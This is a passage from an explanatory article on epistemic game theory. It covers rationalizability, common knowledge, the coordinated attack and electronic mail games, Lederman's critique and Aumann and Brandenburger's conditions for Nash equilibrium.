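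A little doubt matters more, because it can leave a wide range of choices open, whereas complete certainty at every level leaves only one. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob is not rational and will pick 100. The average she expects can then be as high as 70, which raises her cap from 44.4 to 46.7. If each player has the same 10% doubt at every further level, the cap falls towards 16.7 but never below it. It stops there because a player who expects 16.7 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1 expects 25 on average, and two thirds of 25 is 16.7.

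### Why a choice that no belief supports must be dominated

In both games, some choices dropped out because no conjecture supported them, and others because another choice was always better. According to Battigalli's slides, these two reasons always coincide if mixed strategies count among the alternatives and a player's own choice is no evidence about the others' choices. This dominance lemma also holds when the player gives positive probability only to some of the others' strategies, if dominance is checked against those strategies alone, so it applies again after each round of removals.

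One direction is easy to prove. If a mixture does better than a strategy s against everything the others might do, it also does better on average under any conjecture about their play, so at least one strategy in the mixture does better than s under that conjecture.

The other direction is harder, because different conjectures may make different strategies better than s, and the proof has to find a single mixture that beats s everywhere. For two players, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* derives it from the minimax theorem:

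1. Invent a zero-sum game in which Ann's payoff is the amount by which her choice beats s, and an adversary picks Bob's strategy to make that amount small.
2. Because s is never a best reply, Ann can get more than zero against any mixture the adversary announces in advance.
3. By the minimax theorem, going first costs Ann nothing if she may randomise. So she has one mixture that gets more than zero on average whatever the adversary picks.
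4. That mixture beats s against every strategy of Bob's, so it strictly dominates s.

In the earlier example with rain, the mixture is the coin toss, and its guaranteed margin is 0.5. According to *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (Long, 2024), a dominating mixture never needs more strategies than the opponent has. If Bob has two strategies left, for example, Ann only has to check mixtures of two.

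### Common belief and iterated elimination

The lemma suggests a mechanical procedure. Remove every strictly dominated strategy from the game, then every strategy that has become strictly dominated in the smaller game, and repeat until nothing more goes. Game theorists call this iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. In a finite game the order of removal makes no difference, because a strategy that is worse than another against all of Bob's options is still worse against any selection of them. (With weak dominance, the order can matter.)

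Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, assumed that players treat each other's choices as uncertain events, that they all obey Savage's axioms, and that this is common knowledge. Ann must then be able to justify her choice by a conjecture about what Bob will do. If her conjecture gives a strategy of Bob's positive probability, she must be able to name a conjecture that would justify that strategy for him, and so on without end. Bernheim called a strategy rationalizable if such a chain of justifications exists. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, developed the same idea independently.

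With two players, the rationalizable strategies are exactly those that survive iterated elimination. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, and Tan and Werlang (1988) showed that if the players are rational and there is common belief in rationality, every player's choice survives elimination. Conversely, for any combination of surviving strategies, there are beliefs under which rational players with common belief in rationality choose that combination.

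The first part follows by adding one order of belief at a time. By the lemma, a rational player's choice survives the first round. Now suppose that rational players with mutual belief in rationality of orders 1 to k − 1 make choices that survive k rounds. If they also have mutual belief of order k, Ann is certain that Bob's choice survives k rounds. Her own choice is a best reply to a conjecture about only those surviving strategies, so nothing dominates it in the remaining game, and it survives round k + 1. Under common belief, the players' choices therefore survive every round.

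For the second part, when elimination stops, no remaining strategy is dominated in the remaining game. By the lemma, each is therefore a best reply, among the remaining strategies, to some conjecture about the others' remaining strategies. Any strategy that does best against that conjecture in the original game would have been a best reply in every round, so elimination could not have removed it. The survivor does at least as well against the conjecture as every remaining strategy, including that one, so it is a best reply in the original game too.

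For each surviving strategy, we can imagine a player who picks it, has the conjecture that justifies it, and is certain that the others are also among these imagined players. Every imagined player is rational, so each is certain that the others are rational, certain that the others are certain of this, and so on. This is called common belief in rationality.

The result does not depend much on how one models belief. In a 2012 survey, Bonanno proves a version without probabilities, in which players only have a list of what the others might do, and a choice is irrational only if some other choice does better against everything on the list. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, state the result for common knowledge instead of common belief and get the same strategies. They also point out that the players need not start from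 the same probabilities.

In a finite game, finitely many orders of mutual belief in rationality settle which strategies survive. Each round of elimination removes at least one strategy, and every player must keep at least one. With two players and three strategies each, elimination therefore takes at most four rounds, so mutual belief of orders 1 to 3 is enough. In one of Bonanno's examples, each player has four strategies and elimination takes four rounds. Each round removes one strategy, alternating between the players and starting with the second. Each removal after the first depends on the one before it, so a player who stops reasoning early may still consider a strategy that the next step would exclude.

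### Three players and correlated conjectures

Like the lemma, the theorem requires that, with three or more players, a player be allowed to think the others' choices are correlated. Brandenburger and Dekel illustrate why this matters with a game between three players, here called Ann, Bob and Charles. Ann picks up or down, Bob picks left or right, and Charles picks A, B or C. Each cell lists their payoffs in that order.

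| Ann and Bob | Charles: A | Charles: B | Charles: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **up, left** | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 0.7 | 1, 1, 0 |
| **up, right** | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| **down, left** | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| **down, right** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0.7 | 0, 0, 1 |

If Charles thinks that up with left and down with right each have probability 1/2, then B earns him 0.7, while A and C each earn him 0.5 on average, so B is his best reply.

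But suppose he thinks that Ann and Bob choose independently, with probability p for up and q for left. Then his expected payoff is p from A and 1 − p from C. B succeeds with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is a weighted average of p and 1 − p and so cannot exceed the larger of them. B yields only 0.7 when it succeeds, so the better of A and C always has a higher expected payoff.

If the players must regard each other's choices as independent, Ann and Bob can rule out Charles choosing B. Up then always earns Ann 1 and down earns her 0, and left always earns Bob 1 and right earns him 0. Ann therefore picks up, Bob picks left, and Charles picks A. If correlated conjectures are allowed, no choice can be ruled out, so all twelve outcomes are consistent with common belief in rationality.

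Bernheim and Pearce originally required independence, so with three or more players their notion can exclude strategies that survive iterated elimination. Independence does not follow from common belief in rationality, though it is a reasonable extra assumption in some settings. Even if Ann and Bob choose separately and neither can influence the other, Charles's beliefs about their choices can be correlated. If he thinks they learned the game from the same teacher, and does not know what the teacher recommended, then learning Ann's choice would give him information about Bob's. Brandenburger and Dekel consider independence appropriate for something like a laboratory, where the players sit in separate rooms and the game's description includes any signal they could share. Elsewhere, players may have many shared signals that the description leaves out.

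### What common belief leaves open

Common belief in rationality does not prevent the mismatch in which Ann picks x, Bob picks c and each gets 1. Ann may pick x because she expects Bob to pick l, believing that he expects x from her and thinks she expects l, and so on. Bob may pick c because he expects Ann to pick y, believing that she expects c from him, and so on. Neither ever has to suppose that anyone is irrational. Each correctly believes that the other is rational but wrongly predicts what the other will do.

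The same outcome can occur without any false certainty. If Ann thinks l and c equally likely, x and y each earn her 2 on average. If Bob thinks x and y equally likely, l and c each earn him 2. If they both hold these conjectures and this is common belief, either x or y is rational for Ann and either l or c is rational for Bob, so she may pick x when he picks c. Rationality cannot rule this out, because each is choosing well given reasonable uncertainty about the other.

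The pair x and c is not a Nash equilibrium, and Pearce noted that combinations of rationalizable strategies need not be equilibria. In Bernheim's example, each player has four strategies, and in the only equilibrium both use their second strategy and get 3. The fourth strategies drop out much as r and z do. The first and third strategies justify each other in a cycle, so all of them are rationalizable. Bernheim observed that if the players kept to these and were equally likely to outguess each other, each would get 3.5 on average. So a player who departs from the equilibrium need not be making a mistake, and both players might prefer to do so.

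Sugden's pennies game is a still more extreme case. Every choice is a best reply to some choice of the other player, so elimination removes nothing and all four outcomes remain. The circles of expectation Sugden described are the kind of endless chains of justification that Bernheim required. Sugden saw a player with no ground for any particular probability, while Bernheim would see a player with several rationalizable strategies, but both can agree that common belief in rationality does not determine which strategy to play.

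A shared custom may narrow the players' choices further than common belief in rationality does. If Ann and Bob come from a town where everyone plays x and l, and they both believe this and believe that they both believe it, then x and l are the only choices consistent with their beliefs. Each is the unique best reply to the other, so the custom is compatible with common belief in rationality. The same would be true of a town where everyone plays y and c. *Epistemic Game Theory* concludes that an outside observer who doesn't know what else the players commonly believe has to allow for every strategy that survives elimination.

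## Common knowledge of rationality

Game theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality, which is slightly stronger than common belief in rationality. It means that all the players are rational, all of them know this, all of them know that all of them know it, and so on without end. Knowledge can't be false, so players with common knowledge of rationality really are rational. Halpern and Moses found that the same strategies survive on either assumption. It is less clear how real people could have common knowledge, since nobody can think an endless list of thoughts.

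### Two definitions

The philosopher David Lewis offered an answer in his book *Convention* (1969). Suppose a class is waiting for its instructor, and one student says aloud that he has just told her he will be late. On Lewis's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) sets out formally, the remark is a shared basis from which everyone can infer each further level of knowledge. Four conditions have to hold:

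- Everyone has reason to believe that the student made the remark.
- The remark gives everyone reason to believe that the others have reason to believe this too, since they can see one another listening.
- The remark gives everyone reason to believe that the instructor will be late.
- The students know that they would all draw the same conclusions from the remark.

Ann, who is in the class, concludes from the remark that the instructor will be late. She knows that Bob heard it too and reasons as she does, so she concludes that he has reason to expect a late start. Bob can conclude the same about her. Ann knows this, so she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe that she expects a late start. The argument repeats at every level, so four conditions generate the endless list. Nobody has to think through the list, because Lewis was describing what people have reason to believe, which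 may be far more than they actually think. He later regretted using the word "knowledge", since the remark might have been false.

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann defined an event as common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. He proved that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they now give an event different probabilities.

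In Aumann's model, a person knows a fact if it holds in every possible state that her information leaves open. Two states are linked if at least one person cannot tell them apart. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state that a chain of these links connects to the actual state.

The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) give an example with six states. Ann learns only whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} or {6}, and Bob learns only whether it is in {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} or {6}. Consider a fact that holds in states 3 to 6. If the actual state is 5, both know the fact, and both know that both know it. But Ann can't rule out state 4. In state 4, Bob couldn't rule out state 3, and in state 3, Ann couldn't rule out state 2, where the fact is false. So mutual knowledge stops at order 2. In state 6, both know the exact state, and the fact is common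 knowledge.

Liang also gives an equivalent definition that is closer to Lewis's. A fact is common knowledge if it follows from some event, such as the student's remark, that everyone knows about whenever it happens. Some theorists still think the two accounts differ in substance, including Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden, who built their own formal model of Lewis's idea.

### What a public announcement adds

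The usual illustration is an old puzzle about dirty faces. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, three diners have been eating spare ribs and all have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other two faces but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, and that he will keep ringing the dinner bell until everyone who is messy has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first two rings, but at the third all three reach for their napkins.

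The cook told them something new, even though they could already see that someone was messy. Before he spoke, Cathy saw two messy faces and couldn't rule out that her own was clean. If it were, Jennifer would see only Mark's messy face and couldn't rule out that hers was clean too. If both were clean, Mark would see two clean faces and couldn't rule out that nobody was messy. So everyone knew that somebody was messy, and everyone knew that everyone knew it, but the third order of knowledge, in which everyone knows that too, was missing. In general, with k dirty faces, mutual knowledge reaches only order k − 1 before the announcement. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) explains this using children with muddy foreheads.

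The announcement rules out the state with no messy faces, and does so for everyone at once. After that, the bell does the rest:

1. A single messy diner would see two clean faces and wipe at the first ring. Nobody does, so at least two are messy.
2. If exactly two were messy, each of them would see one messy face and one clean one, and would wipe at the second ring. Nobody does, so all three are messy.

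If the cook had whispered the same sentence to each diner in private, nobody would have learned anything. Three diners need only third-order knowledge, but a public announcement creates common knowledge, which includes every order, so it works for any number of diners.

The diners also rely on each other's reasoning. If Cathy suspects that Jennifer is slow, Jennifer's stillness at the second ring may mean only that she failed to make the inference. So the solution requires the diners to know things about each other's reasoning that the cook never announced.

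### Why assume it of players?

A public statement of the rules can make a game common knowledge, but it is hard to find an event that does the same for the players' rationality. Lewis's fourth condition for common knowledge already requires people to know that the others would draw the same conclusions, so a public event can't supply that knowledge by itself. Theorists therefore tend to assume common knowledge of rationality rather than argue that anyone has it.

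One defence of assuming common knowledge of rationality is that it is an idealisation. The philosopher Harvey Lederman compares it to the point masses of classical physics. No planet is a point, but physicists know when treating it as one gives the right orbit. His *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017) describes the assumption as a technical simplification that makes models tractable and gives them rich predictions. In the game where each of two players tries to name two thirds of the other's number, for example, the assumption leads to a single answer. Without it, a theorist has to decide how much the players doubt each other's rationality and what an irrational player would pick.

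Another defence of assuming common knowledge of rationality concerns the theory of rational play itself. Suppose a game theorist publishes a book on rational play, and everyone reads it and knows that everyone has. If the book's advice were good only while the other players hadn't read it, publishing it would make it wrong, just as a forecast can change the behaviour it predicts. So a publishable theory has to recommend choices that are still good when everyone expects everyone to follow them. This is a good reason to study players with common knowledge of rationality, but it gives no reason to think that particular players have read the book or would follow it if they had.

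### Two generals and a messenger

Common knowledge can also be too strong a requirement. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem from computer science, where machines have to agree over unreliable connections. Two generals camp on opposite hills with the enemy between them. If both attack at once, they win, but if only one attacks, that general's division suffers a disastrous defeat. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

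General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it reaches General B. But A doesn't know it arrived, and B realises that A may hold back for this reason, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge it, and so on.

No number of acknowledgements is enough. Suppose the generals have agreed that both will attack once a certain number of messages have got through, and that no smaller number would do. The general who sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he will attack either way. If the plan must never leave one general attacking alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary. The same reasoning rules out each earlier message in turn, until the generals would have to attack without having communicated at all.

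Fagin and colleagues describe how Halpern and Moses connected the generals' problem with common knowledge. Under any plan that rules out a lone attack, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. But if any message may fail to arrive, messages can't create new common knowledge. So if the generals would not attack without communicating, they never attack under a plan that rules out a lone attack.

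Guaranteed delivery is not enough for common knowledge either. Suppose every message from Alice reaches Bob within a nanosecond, and both know this, but Alice's message doesn't include the time she sent it. After one nanosecond, Alice knows that Bob knows she sent it. She needs a second nanosecond to know that he knows that she knows that he knows, and each further step of this kind takes another nanosecond, so they never reach common knowledge. If the two share a clock and the message includes the time, the fact that Alice sent it becomes common knowledge one nanosecond later. People can only acquire common knowledge at the same moment, and the shared clock lets Alice and Bob identify that moment.

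### The electronic mail game

Players can fail to coordinate even if, like sensible generals, they accept reasonable risks instead of insisting on a guarantee. *The Electronic Mail Game*, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1989), describes a game where this happens to two players who exchange automatic messages. The payoffs here are from the variant that Lederman uses.

Ann and Bob each choose between a safe act, which always pays 0, and a risky one. The risky act pays 1 if conditions are favourable and the other player also takes the risk. Otherwise it loses 2, so it is worth taking only if the chance of success is at least 2/3. A fair coin decides whether conditions are favourable, and only Ann learns the result. If they are favourable, her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's, and the two computers keep replying to each other until a message is lost. Each message is lost with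 probability 1/10. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent, and chooses.

| Conditions | Sent by Ann's computer | Sent by Bob's computer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| unfavourable | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| favourable | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| favourable | 1 | 1 | 0.045 |
| favourable | 2 | 1 | 0.0405 |
| favourable | 2 | 2 | 0.03645 |

The list continues in the same way, each probability being nine tenths of the one before it. Now consider the players in order of how much they have heard:

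1. If Ann's computer sent nothing, conditions are unfavourable, so she plays safe.
2. If Bob's computer sent nothing, either conditions are unfavourable or Ann's first message failed. The odds are 0.5 to 0.05, so he gives these possibilities probabilities of 10/11 and 1/11. Even if he is sure that Ann would take the risk in the second case, his expected payoff from taking it is −2 × 10/11 + 1 × 1/11 = −19/11, or about −1.73. He plays safe.
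3. If Ann's computer sent exactly one message, either that message failed or Bob's reply did. She gives these probabilities of 10/19 and 9/19. In the first case Bob's computer sent nothing, and she has just worked out that he will play safe. Even if he takes the risk in the second case, she expects −2 × 10/19 + 1 × 9/19 = −11/19, or about −0.58. She plays safe.

The same calculation then repeats for each further message. A player whose last message brought no answer always thinks it slightly more likely that the message failed than that the answer did. If the message failed, the other player has sent fewer messages and, by the previous step, will play safe. The chance that the risky choice succeeds is therefore below one half, but it would have to be at least 2/3 to be worth taking. So both players play safe no matter how many messages they have sent. More reliable computers don't help, because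 the chance that one's own message failed stays above one half however rare failures are.

If conditions are favourable, the computers send ten messages on average. By then both players know that conditions are favourable, know that the other knows it, and so on for several more levels. If this were common knowledge, both could take the risk and earn 1, but without common knowledge neither does in equilibrium. Rubinstein thought this counterintuitive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia asks whether we wouldn't expect a player to take the risk after seventeen messages.

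Bob's choice in step 2 requires only that he is rational, because he loses 2 from the risky act in unfavourable conditions whatever Ann does. Ann's choice in step 3 requires her to believe that he is rational, and each later step requires one more order of belief. To rule out the risky act for Ann after two messages, we need mutual belief in rationality up to order 3, and after seventeen messages up to order 33. To rule it out after every number of messages, we need common belief in rationality.

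### What people do

Real players mostly do not follow the induction. Lederman reports that in experiments on games similar to the mail game, inexperienced players take the risky act quite often after only a few messages. He cites work by Colin Camerer, Frank Heinemann and colleagues, Terri Kneeland, and Kyle Thomas and colleagues. Such behaviour needn't be irrational. A rational player who takes the risk after her computer has sent three messages departs from the theory only if mutual belief in rationality reaches order 5.

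Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, asked people to choose between working alone for a sure profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner made the same choice. More people tried to work together when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both than when each had learned them privately or from a messenger. This suggests that people care whether information is public. Lederman accepts that, but argues that such experiments do not distinguish common knowledge, with its endless levels, from an everyday sense that something is out in the open.

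### Lederman's argument

For Lederman, the mistake lies in the theory, and he locates it by setting out three claims about the generals that can't all be true:

- Rational generals attack only if they have common belief that they will attack.
- Generals who exchange messages that may fail never reach common belief that they will attack.
- It can be rational to attack after a finite number of messages.

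He defends the last of these in an undemanding sense of "rational", in which an act is rational if it makes sense. Attacking after seventeen messages makes sense, and people in experiments do the equivalent. A theorist could call them confused, but people in ordinary life often rely on messages that may not have arrived. It is a tolerable problem if a theory implies that people are mistaken in a few odd experiments, but a much more serious one if it implies that they are mistaken in most everyday coordination.

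One could instead say that five or six messages are enough to produce common belief. Lederman grants that some people may think so because they haven't considered the matter closely. But a general can see exactly where the chain of knowledge ends and attack anyway. He can reason that the other general has received three messages, that any sensible person would attack after three, and that he should therefore attack too.

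This leaves the claim that rational generals need common belief that they will attack. Its proof uses two assumptions: a general attacks only if he believes that the other will, and a general who attacks believes that he is attacking. So if both attack, both believe that both are attacking. If they also believe that the two assumptions hold for each other, then both believe that both believe that both are attacking. Each further order of belief in the assumptions yields one more order of belief in the attack. Rationality alone is therefore not enough for the proof, which also requires common belief that the generals are rational. Lederman shows that if we replace this common belief with mutual belief of any finite order, the conclusion no longer follows.

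He illustrates this with two generals who have never met. Each thinks the other might be a fanatic, who will attack whatever the cost to his soldiers, and that the other might think the same of him. Each then sends and receives one message that reads "I will attack only if I believe that you will". Afterwards both believe that both are rational, and both believe that both believe it, but the third order of belief is missing. A general can now have a good reason to attack even if neither is a fanatic. For instance, General A may think that General B believes A still takes B for a fanatic. B would then expect A to attack, because A would be counting on B's attack, and so B would attack too. If A believes this, A should attack as well.

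Lederman argues that the paradox does not return if we add to the story that the generals have common belief in their rationality. With that addition, they couldn't attack, but this is not paradoxical, because our intuition was that rational people could attack. We have no strong intuition about rational people who also have endless layers of certainty about one another.

The same repair works in the mail game. Suppose Ann may be of an irrational type who takes the risk whenever her computer has sent at least one message, although her expected payoff from it after one message is −11/19. In Lederman's model, one type of Bob gives this irrational Ann a probability of 0.6 and gives the remaining 0.4 to a cautious Ann, who takes the risk only after two or more messages. If his computer has sent one message, the risky act earns him 1 against the irrational Ann and −11/19 on average against the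 cautious one. His expected payoff is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 11/19 = 7/19, so he rationally takes the risk. The cautious Ann is rational to take it after two messages, because she thinks she is probably facing this type of Bob. A second type of Bob in the model is certain that he is facing the cautious Ann. When he meets her, both are rational and each is certain that the other is rational, yet they coordinate after two messages each.

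The 0.6 matters because a small doubt at every level would not be enough. Suppose it is common knowledge that each player gives only a 10% chance that the other always takes the risk. After Ann's computer has sent one message, she gives a probability of 10/19 that Bob's has sent none, in which case he would play safe nine times in ten. The chance that he takes the risk is therefore at most 10/19, about 0.53. That is less than 2/3, so the induction continues as before. With these payoffs and this failure rate, the argument fails only if the common doubt exceeds 11/30, about 37%. So if people take the risk because they lack common belief in rationality, they must have a large doubt at some level. That is believable if the doubt is about how many steps the other player will reason through, but much less so if it is a fear that the other player is a fanatic.

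Lederman concludes only that at least one of the theory's background assumptions of common knowledge is false, and he uses rationality to illustrate how dropping one can help. One could instead drop the assumption that the generals have common knowledge that anyone who believes two things also believes both together. He thinks the assumption about rationality is more likely to be false, because models of limited reasoning, in which players go through only a few steps, fit the experiments better than models with common knowledge of rationality. He also doubts that rationality could ever require such knowledge, because expected utility theory requires certainty about the laws of logic, and another person's rationality is not a law of logic. He agrees with Kadane and Larkey on this, but allows that strategic reasoning may help a player who has no probabilities for the others' choices.

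In 2021, the philosopher Richmond Thomason objected to the commonsense notion of rationality used in this argument. He thinks we should look instead at how people deliberate and come to share attitudes.

### Does coordination need common knowledge?

Many theorists have drawn the opposite lesson from the generals. Fagin and colleagues call common knowledge a prerequisite for agreement and coordinated action. They accept that nobody strictly attains it in practice, because there is always some uncertainty about timing. They resolve this paradox by describing the world more coarsely, so that nearly simultaneous events count as simultaneous, or by requiring less than perfect coordination.

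Much of the conflict with Lederman disappears once we distinguish plans that guarantee coordination from plans that make it very likely. The theorems of Halpern and Moses concern plans that never leave one general attacking alone, and such plans do require common knowledge. Suppose instead that General A sends three messengers, each with a 0.9 chance of getting through, and attacks regardless, while B attacks if any messenger arrives. A then attacks alone once in a thousand times. Most commanders would accept that risk, even though the generals gain no new common knowledge.

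This doesn't yet explain the mail game, where the players accept risks and still can't coordinate. A measure that the economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed in 1989 does. An event is *common p-belief* if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on. Common knowledge instead requires certainty at every level. The players in the mail game are certain at many levels, but then their confidence drops sharply, because one player thinks it only 9/19 likely that the last message arrived. So they never have common p-belief that conditions are favourable for any p above 9/19, or about 0.47. With a lower failure rate, this figure rises towards one half but never reaches it.

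By Monderer and Samet's measure, a long exchange of messages is far from common knowledge. Liang notes that theorists disagree about whether Rubinstein's result should surprise us, partly because the information in the game doesn't approach full information smoothly as message failures become rarer. The measure supports those who are not surprised.

If we remove the automatic replies, the players can coordinate. Ann's computer sends one message, and Bob's doesn't reply. If conditions are favourable, Ann thinks it 90% likely that Bob received the message, so taking the risk earns her 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average if he takes it whenever he receives one. He does, because the message tells him that conditions are favourable and that Ann will take the risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Monderer and Samet found that coordination is possible in this version, although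 the players have at most first-order mutual knowledge that conditions are favourable. Automatic replies make coordination harder because a player who gets no reply becomes less confident that the other received the last message.

Coordination also depends on who receives the messages. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can take the risk with only mutual knowledge if messages rarely fail. *Faulty Communication*, however, finds that the original result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all together.

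Players might also coordinate despite the replies because the gain from breaking an agreement can be too small to bother with. Suppose Ann and Bob agree beforehand that each will take the risk whenever his or her computer has sent at least one message. Ann then earns 0.35 on average, and she could raise this to 0.405 by playing safe after exactly one message. She may ignore a gain of 0.055 when she chooses a rule in advance, even though she would gain 11/19 by playing safe once she saw that her computer had sent exactly one message. Monderer and Samet distinguish between requiring the gain to be small in advance and requiring it to be small once a player knows her situation, and the agreement meets only the first requirement.

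### Fragile predictions

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2007 that the fragility in Rubinstein's game is very general. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability*, they keep common knowledge of rationality and vary what the players believe about the payoffs. They prove that for any player and any of her rationalizable strategies, there is another player whose beliefs are arbitrarily close to hers, up to any finite order, and for whom that strategy is the only rationalizable one. The theorem assumes that the players can conceive of a wide enough range of payoffs, including, for each strategy, some payoffs that would make it dominant.

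When favourable conditions are common knowledge, both the safe act and the risky one are rationalizable. The mail game's messages change beliefs only at high orders, yet they leave the safe act as the only rationalizable one. But if the risky act were also best under some conditions whatever the other player did, we could design an exchange of messages that left the risky act as the only rationalizable one. A theorist who knows only the first ten orders of the players' beliefs can't tell these cases apart. She can still rule out strategies that iterated elimination removes when she assumes the payoffs are common knowledge, because a small enough change in beliefs doesn't bring them back. If she uses a further principle to choose among the remaining strategies, her choice depends on beliefs at orders she can't observe.

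## What Nash equilibrium adds to common knowledge of rationality

If Ann picks x while Bob picks c, each gets 1, and either could have had 3 by switching alone. Both may still be rational, and their rationality may even be common knowledge. So common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium, although people often suppose it does. Ann and Bob can also start from the same probabilities, have common knowledge of that too, and still pick x and c. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, an essay mostly about learning and natural selection, claims instead that players who meet these conditions can deduce and play an equilibrium.

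The opposite mistake is to think that equilibrium requires common knowledge of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects both ideas.

In the simplest case, Ann and Bob go wrong because each mispredicts the other. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) starts from the observation that players will be in equilibrium if each is rational and knows their own payoffs and the others' choices. Each player's choice is then a best reply to what the others actually do. The players don't need to know that anyone else is rational or has predicted them correctly.

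### Equilibrium among players who doubt each other

Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each pick high or low. If both pick high, each gets 2. If both pick low, each gets 1, and if they pick differently, neither gets anything. Both players picking high is an equilibrium, and so is both picking low.

To describe what the players believe, Aumann and Brandenburger use *types*. A type is a label for one possible version of a player. It fixes what that version picks and how likely she thinks each version of the other player is. This settles her beliefs about the other's choice, about the other's beliefs, and so on through every order. Each player in the example has three types, and every type thinks that the other player is equally likely to be either of two types:

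| Type | Picks | Thinks the other player is |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 1 | high | Bob 1 or Bob 2 |
| Ann 2 | low | Bob 1 or Bob 3 |
| Ann 3 | low | Bob 2 or Bob 3 |
| Bob 1 | high | Ann 1 or Ann 2 |
| Bob 2 | low | Ann 1 or Ann 3 |
| Bob 3 | low | Ann 2 or Ann 3 |

Suppose the actual players are Ann 3 and Bob 3. Ann is certain that Bob will pick low, because both types she considers possible pick low, and her best reply is also low. The same is true of Bob, so they play an equilibrium and get 1 each.

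But Ann gives a probability of one half to Bob 2, who is irrational. Bob 2 thinks Ann is as likely to pick high as low, so high would earn him 1 on average, yet he picks low, which earns him 0.5. Bob also gives a probability of one half to Ann being irrational. The players are therefore in equilibrium without even first-order mutual belief in rationality.

### Knowing what the other player expects

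Aumann and Brandenburger's main result for two players is that if there is mutual knowledge of the payoffs, of the players' rationality and of their conjectures, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. The players don't have to know each other's choices, which they rarely do when they choose at the same time. "Knowledge" here means only belief with probability 1, but the players still can't be wrong about the conjectures. Each is certain of her own, so if both are certain what the two conjectures are, they are right.

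The proof is short:

1. Take any strategy of Ann's to which Bob's conjecture gives a positive probability.
2. Bob is certain of Ann's payoffs, of her conjecture about him and of her rationality.
3. That strategy must therefore be a best reply to her conjecture. Otherwise he would be giving a positive probability to something he is certain will not happen.
4. By the same argument, every strategy of Bob's to which Ann gives a positive probability is a best reply to his conjecture.
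5. So if we read Bob's conjecture as a mixed strategy for Ann, and hers as a mixed strategy for Bob, each is a best reply to the other.

The argument uses only one order of mutual knowledge. That knowledge is missing when Ann is sure Bob will play l and Bob is sure Ann will play y, because she thinks he expects x, so she is wrong about his conjecture.

The result is about what players expect each other to do, and it doesn't determine what they do. In the earlier example, Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to play l or c, and Bob thinks Ann is equally likely to play x or y. These conjectures form an equilibrium, but even if Ann and Bob know each other's conjectures, she may pick x while he picks c.

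### A third player

With three players, Ann and Bob may hold different conjectures about Charles, which leaves no single mixed strategy to assign to him. Even when they agree, the three players' conjectures may not form an equilibrium. One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, retold here with coins, shows why. Ann and Bob each put down a coin. Ann gets 1 if the coins match, and Bob gets 1 if they differ. Charles can take a sure 2 or bet on a match, which pays him 3 if he is right and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, Ann and Bob are each equally likely to show heads or tails. The bet is then worth 1.5 to Charles, so he takes the 2.

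Now suppose Charles agrees that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but thinks there is a 3/4 chance that they will match. The bet is worth 2.25 to him, so he makes it. Ann and Bob know that he will bet, and each thinks the other's coin is equally likely to show either side. All of this can be common knowledge, along with everyone's rationality. Any two players agree about the third, but their conjectures do not form an equilibrium, because equilibrium treats the coins as independent, and betting would then be a bad reply.

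To rule this out, Aumann and Brandenburger assume a *common prior*, which means that the players' probabilities can differ only if their information differs. Ann thinks there is a 1/2 chance of a match, Charles thinks it is 3/4, and both figures are common knowledge. Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem shows that this cannot happen between people with a common prior.

Aumann and Brandenburger's result for three or more players requires a common prior, mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of rationality, and *common* knowledge of the conjectures. If Ann's conjecture is common knowledge, it must be the same whichever strategy she picks. Given a common prior, this means her choice carries no information about the others' choices. The same is true of every other player, so the choices are independent, and all the other players have the same conjecture about Charles.

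A common prior alone is not enough for equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger construct a version of the coin game with a common prior in which everyone knows the conjectures, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on up to any finite order, yet Charles can still make his bet. So common knowledge matters for equilibrium among three or more players, but it is common knowledge of their conjectures, not of their rationality. Aumann wrote in 1987 that common knowledge of the model underlies all of game theory, and he and Brandenburger withdrew the claim in 1995.

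### Mixed strategies as beliefs

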